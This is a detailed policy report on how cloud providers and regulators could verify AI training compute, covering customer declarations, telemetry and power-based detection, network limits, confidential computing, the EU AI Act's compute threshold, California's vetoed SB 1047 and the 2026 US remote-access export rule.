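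*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that RAND, based on its model, recommends pairing compute-based detection with other approaches, such as know-your-customer checks. Seferis and Fist already rely on those checks, and they monitor rate, bandwidth and data exchange as well as total operations, so their proposal is not the kind of monitoring that RAND found inadequate. But they assume that the provider knows who the customer is, and a developer that wanted to hide a run would gain most by disguising its identity. For the few customers with tens of thousands of chips, a provider would probably learn more by finding out who owns each company than by refining its count of operations.

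## Checking a customer's own declaration of a run

A provider can also ask the customer what it trained and how many operations the run took, then compare the answer with its own records. The customer can calculate the total far more accurately than the provider can estimate it, but may have a reason to understate the figure. The declaration gives the provider a specific claim to test, and the provider will be able to catch some false declarations using the customer's bill alone.

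### The process Heim and colleagues propose

Heim and colleagues outline a process that begins before any customer declares a run. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of server. The provider then collects readings from jobs it has run or simulated on each configuration, and labels each job as training, inference or something else. It uses this data to set thresholds that separate the categories, or to train a classifier.

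When a customer wants one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks the customer to declare what the hardware is for. An automated classifier then checks the declaration against the readings, and staff follow up if the result is doubtful. Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

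Collecting the labelled data could be expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, a one-day rehearsal on 19,500 H100s would cost $1.4 million. Providers with similar hardware could share their data, as Heim and colleagues recommend. A provider might also take labels from past customers' declarations, but a classifier trained on false declarations would learn to accept disguised training.

### An invented customer

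Suppose a customer rents 19,500 H100s for 90 days. The chips could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations in that time at their dense 16-bit peak. The customer declares a single run of 6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, on a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. These figures are consistent under the 6 × N × D formula, and the declared run is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below 10^26.

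| Customer's statement | Provider's evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19,500 H100s for 90 days | Bill | Confirmed |
| The whole cluster was training | Traffic between servers, classifier | Supported, but perhaps more than one model |
| 6 × 10^25 operations | Bill, hardware counters | Plausible |
| 16-bit arithmetic | Hardware counters, if readable | Often unknown |
| 500 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | None | Unknown |
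| No earlier training elsewhere | None | Unknown |

The declared run needs an average utilization of 40%, which is within the range Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B. So although the customer rented capacity for 9 × 10^25 more operations than it declared, the gap is not evidence of a second run. If the customer had claimed to finish in 60 days on the same chips, the run would have needed 60% utilization, and the provider would have had good reason to question the claim.

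The number format matters more. To reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, the customer would have needed 67% utilization, which is implausibly high. The cluster's capacity doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so 33% would have been enough. A customer could therefore hide a run of more than 10^26 operations by declaring 8-bit training as 16-bit.

Suppose the provider can read the hardware counters, and they show 7.2 × 10^25 operations, all in 16-bit arithmetic. This rules out a hidden 8-bit run but leaves 1.2 × 10^25 operations that the customer did not declare. They may all belong to the declared run, since recalculating the forward pass to save memory could account for up to 2 × 10^25. But they would also be enough to train a second model above the EU threshold. The provider would probably need the customer's own job logs to find out which explanation is correct.

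The customer might also have started from a model it had already trained elsewhere with 5 × 10^25 operations, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The provider meters incoming data, but the model's upload would be hard to spot because it is much smaller than the training data. At two bytes each, 500 billion parameters take up 1 terabyte, while 20 trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes.

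### Looking for undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Two test whether declared work happened as stated and whether it complied with the rules. The other two look for undeclared work, on known clusters and on hidden ones. For this run, an inspector would ask whether it really took 6 × 10^25 operations, whether a run of that size was allowed, what else the 19,500 chips did, and whether the customer used chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. They designed their methods for agreements between rival states, so a domestic regulator might accept less security.

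An inspector could check declared training by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on a trusted cluster and seeing whether the results roughly match. The inspector would need the training code, the data and copies of the model saved during the run, so both sides would have to secure the cluster. Repeating even 1% of the invented customer's run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three weeks at 34% utilization. A developer might also fabricate records that pass the test, so Baker and colleagues call for further checks against this.

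Inspectors could look for undeclared work by recording the traffic between chips or servers and comparing it with what the declared jobs should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related method for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A device would timestamp the traffic and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match the hashes.

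Sensors outside the chips are another option. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by one H200 while it was idle or running inference, then built a detector that flags anything different. Although the detector was built without examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain.

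The detector depends on reference recordings that contain no undeclared activity. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-disguised training entirely and gave no sign that it had failed. The test used only one small model. An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training.

Power readings put only a loose limit on hidden work, because the energy per operation varies with the number format and even with the values being multiplied. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden computing that a perfect power meter could not rule out on A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared format, because hidden work can use a faster format. Under the tightest conditions, which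 include re-running the declared work, it was 0.059 times that capacity. For the invented customer's rental, that would be about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

Employees may be a better source of information for now. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology and that Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. A small, carefully chosen team could still keep a secret, and fewer people may need to know as AI takes over more of the work.

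### Proving a total without revealing the model

Confidential computing, which runs a customer's software in a protected environment that the provider cannot read, could let the customer directly prove the total compute a run used. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then verify which software the customer loaded, a process called attestation.

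The customer and the provider could agree on a small program that counts operations inside this environment and releases only a signed answer, such as "below 10^26". The provider would know that the agreed program had produced the answer but would learn nothing else about the model. To be reliable, the program would have to count operations on every server in the run and add the total from any earlier training.

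Manufacturers already sell the protected environments. NVIDIA offers one for servers with eight H100s or H200s and for B200 and B300 systems with up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin platform extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. The invented customer's chips would fill more than 2,400 eight-chip servers. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, lists a June talk by NVIDIA on how hard it is to attest even dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that even within a single B300 server, a customer can verify the processor and GPUs but not yet the configuration of the switches that connect them.

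The counting program is further from ready. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that offers a limited version of a signed certificate linking a model to the code and data that produced it. They also describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests on a model, but the tests did not measure its training compute.

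*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates billing records as "currently deployable" and customer identity checks as "near-term". Attestation of what a job did and cryptographic proof of training both still require research and development. The review says that confidential computing does not support several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's products now support this, but attesting a whole training cluster remains unsolved.

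Security is another concern. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features. Renting reduces the risk because customers cannot physically tamper with chips in the provider's data centre. But until a counting program exists, turning on confidential mode leaves the provider with less evidence, because the mode disables the chip's counters.

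### Limiting the network to rule out large-scale training

A customer that declares only inference could accept a cluster poorly suited to anything else. Servers training one model together exchange far more data than servers running separate copies of a trained model, so a strict limit on traffic between servers could make large-scale training impractical while barely affecting inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second on traffic between servers, using two servers with two A100s each. They trained two language models across the servers, then generated text, images and video, and measured the traffic. Training used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text generation used about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, both below the limit.

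They also tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work separately and exchange updates only occasionally, here every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor could easily detect.

Blocking such a run is harder than detecting it. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending 10 terabytes takes about 116 days, but sending 100 gigabytes takes only 28 hours, so the limit would delay DiLoCo training of a small model without preventing it. The limit is much more effective against large models, because sending a trillion parameters once, at two bytes each, would take 23 days over a single link.

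Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that their monitor is trivial to fool because it runs on the machines of the company being checked. A cloud provider could avoid much of this problem by setting the network limit on its own switches, which would work even for bare metal servers. But the limit would not stop training inside a single server or group of servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference.

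The limit can also interfere with legitimate work. Loading the invented customer's 1-terabyte model would take more than 11 days at 1 megabyte per second, so the provider would need to allow an exception. Some operators also process a user's prompt on one server and generate the answer on another, which requires fast transfers between the two. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this arrangement. To allow it, a provider would have to put both servers in the same unrestricted group.

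### Who checks the provider, and who pays

A regulator that relies on providers also needs a way to check them. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, licences for providers and a registry of chip sales, which would show whether a provider had left chips out of its reports. Baker and colleagues would use a reporting duty to help assign blame, since a provider's failure to report a violation it should have noticed could indicate complicity. That inference would be unfair to the invented customer's provider if the violation depended on earlier training elsewhere.

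A declaration is harder to check when the provider is also the developer. A bill is good evidence partly because a customer will object to being charged for too many hours and a provider loses money if it records too few. When Google trains a model on its own chips, the declaration and the records used to check it come from the same company. There is also a risk of collusion between close partners, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic and Amazon, as examples of such partners. They recommend outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and would apply the same requirements to a company's internal use of its chips. Nobody has yet settled who would do the outside checking or what records they could demand.

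Stronger proof would also cost customers more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that confidential mode slowed 16-bit training by 11% to 13% on a server with eight B200s. The invented customer's rental would cost about $126 million at $3 per chip-hour, so the same slowdown would add roughly $14 million to $16 million. The cost could be higher because the benchmark did not measure training across several servers, and confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the network and GPU memory.

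A simple declaration takes very little work to prepare, but it could reveal the size of a customer's unreleased model to a provider that sells a competing one. A customer in that position may prefer to send the details to a regulator and have the provider confirm only the chips and hours used.

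## The EU threshold, which follows the model and not the cloud account

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The term covers risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the EU market, for example by endangering public health or security. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The threshold applies to all the computation behind the model, even if the developer split the work among several cloud providers.

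### Which models and companies the threshold covers

The Act defines general-purpose models only loosely, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only forecasts the weather or plays chess does not qualify. A cloud provider that measured 3 × 10^25 operations of training would not know whether the EU threshold applied, because hardware readings do not show what a model is for.

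A developer whose model crosses 10^25 can still seek an exemption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, though the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason to grant it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The duty falls on the model's "provider", which the Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that only rents out the chips does not fit this definition. In the European Commission's examples, a company that hires another to build its model is responsible for that model, and a developer that uploads a model to someone else's online repository stays responsible for it.

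The location of the chips makes no difference. A model that a US company trained in Texas falls under the Act once the company offers it in the EU. Keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid the Act, as Andrš warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). The Commission also treats internal use as covered if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A cloud provider would have to know the customer's business plans to tell whether the Act applied.

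### Whether cloud providers have to report anything

The Act does not oblige a cloud provider to detect or report a customer's training run. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Act gives legal authority to obtain cloud providers' data or to require identity checks on their customers. They expect that getting the data might take new laws or voluntary cooperation. A cloud company that trains and sells its own models has duties under the Act as a developer.

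The Commission's powers over models are also aimed at developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission could presumably demand a developer's cloud invoices, which would give it much of the billing evidence without involving the cloud provider.

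A few days earlier, on 27 July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the Act, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. The 10^25 threshold appears to be unchanged. It had applied since August 2025, and an independent guide to the amendments, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a rule already in force. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments strengthened enforcement by expanding the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and giving it sole oversight of AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

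The Commission can change the threshold without another amendment to the Act. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and regulators can examine only a limited number. They also acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Raising or lowering the threshold would not affect which operations count toward it.

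### What goes into the count

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, says this includes computation for activities such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model) and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table lists the Commission's more specific rules alongside what a cloud provider would probably see.

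| Activity | Does it count? | How it looks to a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Training |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples | Inference |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Inference |
| Training models whose parameters go into the final model | Yes | Separate training jobs, perhaps by other customers |
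| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No | Training |
| Training a larger model for the final one to imitate | No | Training |
| Training a model that only scores the final one's answers | No | Training |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Inference |
| Repeating the forward pass to save memory | No | Extra operations during training |

Even a perfect workload classifier could not produce the EU total, because the total excludes some training and includes some inference. If a cloud provider added up only the training it detected, it would include compute from failed experiments and omit compute used to generate private synthetic data.

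The total depends on what the developer does with the data it generates. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the results, none of that computation counts.

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, can further widen the gap between the compute a customer is billed for and the compute that counts towards a model's legal total. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a large model and then 10^24 to distil it into a small one. The large model's training does not count towards the small model's total. The compute used to generate private training data for the small model does count, though it may be a tiny part of the bill.

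Hardware counters also need correcting because they include repeated forward passes, which the EU total leaves out. The Commission counts operations equally in every number format, so 8-bit operations count in full even though chips perform them faster.

### The narrower rules in the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues proposed classifying computation by how closely it is tied to the model. They would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would normally exclude any other computation, such as that used to create a dataset another developer could reuse.

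Erben and colleagues test the classification on AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, the system searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. It then used the result as a training example, and learning from that example took about 10^11 operations. They count the search, even though it did not change any parameters, because the examples reflected the network's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

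By these figures, more than 99.8% of the computation went into the search. A cloud provider that counted only forward and backward passes over training examples would have missed nearly all of it. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models in a similar way. Generating the answers that a model learns from contributes to its capabilities, so this computation should also count under the Commission's general rule, even though it looks like inference.

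The two sets of rules can give very different totals. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25. They admit that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Under the European Commission's rule, the developer adds up the components and gets 10^26. This closes the loophole, but the developer needs a figure for every component, including any it downloaded from someone else. The cloud provider on whose chips the developer merges the models may see only a short job, because other companies could have trained the components years earlier on other providers' chips.

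### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can calculate its total training compute from its chip use, as a cloud provider would, or from the model's design. For most large dense language models, the second method uses the formula 6 × N × D. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer honestly believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its assumptions.

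A wrong assumption about utilization can alone produce an error of that size. In one example, the Commission assumes 50% utilization for a model that used 370,000 H100-hours and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 34% utilization, the result would be 4.5 × 10^23, or 31% lower. A developer can avoid this error by measuring utilization during the run.

Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. When they compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A much larger gap could mean that a developer had left something out. The Commission requires only one estimate, so it can't make this check unless it asks for the other. Cloud invoices would be good evidence for a second estimate based on hardware.

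Neither method works well when a developer generates private training data with another company's model that it pays to use over the internet. The chips are then on that company's account, and Erben and colleagues point out that a developer cannot track hardware it does not control. The developer also may not know the model's size, so it would have to guess the number of operations.

### A threshold crossed in three parts

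Suppose a developer rents 4,000 H100s from one cloud provider for 60 days and pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 operations. The developer then uses the model on the same account to generate private training data, which takes another 2 × 10^24 operations. It then moves to a second provider and trains the model on this data, using 2 × 10^24 more.

| Work | Operations | What the cloud provider sees |
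|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first provider | 7 × 10^24 | A training run below the threshold |
| Generating private data, first provider | 2 × 10^24 | Inference |
| Later training, second provider | 2 × 10^24 | A much smaller training run |
| EU total | 1.1 × 10^25 | No single record |

All three parts count, so the model passes 10^25, but neither provider has seen a training run of that size. Even if the first provider counted every operation on the account, including the inference, it would get only 9 × 10^24.

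If the first provider had only the bill, it could not rule out a crossing, because 7 × 10^24 operations at 34% utilization imply a 16-bit upper limit of about 2.1 × 10^25. The second provider would calculate an upper limit of only 5.9 × 10^24 and clear the customer, even though the job it hosted took the model over the threshold.

The providers could find the full 1.1 × 10^25 by pooling their records, as Seferis and Fist propose. But if they used telemetry to exclude inference and reduce false alarms, their total would drop back to 9 × 10^24.

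The developer could also change the legal result without changing anything in the cloud records. If it made the synthetic dataset public, it would no longer need to count the 2 × 10^24 operations used to generate it, and the total would fall to 9 × 10^24. Under the classification that Erben and colleagues propose, the total would probably be 9 × 10^24 even if the data stayed private, because another developer could reuse it. An error of up to 30% is also permitted, so a developer whose true total is 1.1 × 10^25 could estimate 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith and still comply with that margin.

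### When one company modifies another's model

Many companies modify models that others have trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the modified version, so the European Commission's guidelines provide a test. The company generally becomes the "provider" of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

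The Commission chose a fraction because each training token takes more operations on a larger model. Under a fixed limit, the same modification could cross the limit on a large model but not on a small one. Few modifications currently come close to a third of the original model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that, for Llama 3.1 405B, one common kind of fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

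If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

A cloud provider that sees only the modification has one of the two numbers it needs. If it correctly measures a fine-tuning job at 5 × 10^24 operations, whether the job crosses the threshold depends entirely on which model the customer started from.

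| Original model | A third of its compute | Is the customer responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Generally not |
| Another company's systemic-risk model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Another company's systemic-risk model, training compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24, the substitute value | Yes |
| The customer's own model | The test does not apply | Yes, already |

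In the last case, the Commission treats later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the new operations count toward its total compute.

This distinction would change the three-part example if an independent company downloaded the model and did the last 2 × 10^24 operations of training itself. That is 29% of the original pre-training, so the company would generally not become responsible for the modified model. The first developer would be responsible only for its own version, at 9 × 10^24. The modified model would have taken the same 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train as before, but neither company would have crossed the threshold by itself. The Commission could still designate the model or decide that the modification was significant despite its size. If the second company had used 4 × 10^24 operations, it would have passed the one-third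 mark, and its total, including the training it inherited, would have been 1.3 × 10^25.

The second cloud provider could not tell from the job whether its customer was the original developer or an independent company. Finding the uploaded model would not be enough to apply the one-third test either, because the provider might be able to estimate roughly how many parameters the model has from the file size, but not how many tokens its developer trained it on.

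## US rules that count rented capacity instead of a model's operations

Whether a model crosses the EU threshold depends on facts that often only its developer has. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by basing duties on how much computing a customer could do, regardless of what it actually runs. The provider knows this capacity from the contract, before the customer starts work, because it depends only on the chips and, in some versions, on how long the customer may keep them. California's legislature passed a bill with such duties in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A stricter US Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

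### California's vetoed duties for cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, mainly regulated developers. It applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted as a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

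A separate section regulated companies that operate computing clusters. The bill defined a cluster as machines that can train AI, are joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Executive Order 14110 used the same peak. The duties began when a customer used resources that "would be sufficient to train a covered model". The operator then needed written procedures to:

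- record the customer's identity, business purpose, source of payment and contact details
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat both checks before each further use, if the customer used such resources repeatedly
- keep the internet addresses and times of access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request
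- shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

A California Assembly committee analysis described these as "know your customer" requirements. The operator had to ask what the customer intended, but it did not have to measure the training run or report it unless the Attorney General asked. By contrast, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required a report on each foreign run.

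The bill did not explain how to decide whether resources were "sufficient". Even a small cluster can perform 10^26 operations if it runs for enough years, so an operator would presumably have multiplied the number of chips by the length of the contract. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, which cost $84 million at $3 per chip-hour. At 34% utilization, they take 83 million chip-hours and cost $248 million. Under the clause on fine-tuning, a customer that already had a covered model needed only 3 × 10^25 operations to make another, or about 8.4 million chip-hours at peak. A cautious operator might therefore have started checking rentals once they reached about $25 million.

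An operator that broke these rules faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. The fines are small compared with the price of the rentals, but the Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an order to comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. These objections apply to the compute threshold, and so to any duty based on it, but Newsom did not argue that cluster operators could not do the checks. SB 53, the AI safety law California enacted a year later, places no such duties on operators.

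### The Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 guidance

US export controls set limits on chips by their speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the measure now in use, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit rate is twice as high, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives the same TPP. TPP is calculated from dense rates, not sparse ones. If a chip's number formats give different results, its TPP is the highest of them.

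The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. For most countries, it capped the total that could arrive by the end of 2027 at about 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. It also controlled the export of some models' parameters, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The Bureau warned that a cloud provider helping certain foreign customers train such a model might be aiding an illegal export, and told providers to ask those customers whether they intended to send the model abroad.

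In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau simultaneously issued guidance on training AI for Chinese companies. A supplier of advanced chips might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use them to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, on behalf of a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The guidance set no minimum amount of computing and depended on the model's purpose, which a cloud provider can rarely know.

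### The licence requirement of November 2026

The rule now in force almost entirely removes purpose as a criterion. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The Bureau decides licence applications case by case.

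The rule applies to customers headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the Bureau's list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. It also applies to customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. It therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, wherever the chips are, but not a French company, however many chips it rents. Indirect access counts too, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by renting to a reseller that serves a Chinese customer. The rule also covers computing power provided "for" such a customer, which would presumably include training a model on its behalf.

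The 12,000,000 TPP can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A large cloud company that moves customers' work between sites may therefore have to add up the TPP at those sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

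It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to customers' combined use. The Bureau's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describe a data centre serving "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. The site needs a licence only if the limit applies to their combined use. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies consider commenting on both the limit and how customers' computing power is added up.

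Deliberately not asking is no defence under the export regulations either, because the 2024 proposal took its definition of "knowledge" from them. The Bureau also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. An exporter selling servers to a Malaysian data centre may know little about who will rent them, so it will have to ask the operator, which has the rental contracts.

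The licence requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the limit to a Chinese customer, the change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The requirement also covers chips built into a foreign-made product. Export controls often exempt such products when they contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption does not apply here.

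Data centres that already provided this much computing power before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could limit their supply of new chips. This matters most to operators that plan to expand or replace their hardware. Public comments close on 19 January, so the Bureau will have less than a month to consider them before the licence deadline.

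The one exception based on use is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media app, which do not need a licence. This exception brings back some of the difficulty that counting chips otherwise avoids, because developers train recommender systems too, and a telemetry classifier would not show whether the exception applied. A provider would need a statement from the customer, and perhaps evidence to support it.

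The rule separately requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this requirement if whoever ships or transfers the chips reports the transaction.

### How much training fits under the limit

It takes about 760 H100s, or 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, to reach the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. NVIDIA's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

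A provider can convert TPP into operations per second by multiplying it by a trillion and dividing by the bit length. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40% utilization, chips with that combined TPP would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU threshold. The table shows how long a customer at the limit would take to reach each threshold.

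| Number format and utilization | Operations per year | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit at 40% | 9.5 × 10^24 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 8-bit at 40% | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6 months | 5.3 years |
| 16-bit at peak | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5 months | 4.2 years |
| 8-bit at peak | 4.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 months | 2.1 years |

Even at a speed no real run would achieve, a customer just under the limit would need more than two years to reach 10^26 operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 20 times as many chips as that customer would have. The limit is about 30% below the rate at which Seferis and Fist would mark a customer for inspection, which they designed to catch a developer that spread a run over three years.

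A training run well below 10^26 operations can still produce a strong model. By the 6 × N × D formula, counting only the active parameters, pre-training DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of 10^26, so a reporting duty set at that level would not have covered it. V3's technical report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same peak rate but slower links between chips. A Chinese developer that rented 2,048 H800s abroad, the number DeepSeek used, would be well over the November rule's limit, but it could stay under the limit by doing the same work on 750 chips over about five months.

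### What the provider no longer has to estimate

To apply this limit, a provider multiplies the number of chips in the contract by the rated performance of that type of chip. It does not need to know the customer's utilization, the number format, or how many models the customer trained, if any. The provider can do this calculation before the service begins, which is essential for a rule that requires permission in advance. A total in operations becomes certain only after the customer has done the work.

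This calculation is simple, but the result gives little information about any model. TPP measures speed, so it doesn't include how long the customer keeps the chips.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Operations at 40% in 16-bit | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for three years | 11 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 10,000 H100s for one day | 158 million | 3.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s for a year, serving a chatbot | 32 million | 2.5 × 10^25, none of it training | Yes |

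The first customer could train a model with more than twice the operations of the EU threshold and stay under the limit. The second could not come close to the EU threshold. The third does no training, but the Bureau intends to include it because the rule is aimed at running advanced models as well as training them.

On newer chips, TPP also depends somewhat on the number format. If the 8-bit rate of NVIDIA's Rubin chips is 4.4 times their 16-bit rate, as Vladimir Nesov says, their TPP is at least 2.2 times what 16-bit arithmetic alone would give. A customer training in 16-bit on Rubin chips would then reach the limit with less than half the useful computing power of a customer on H100s.

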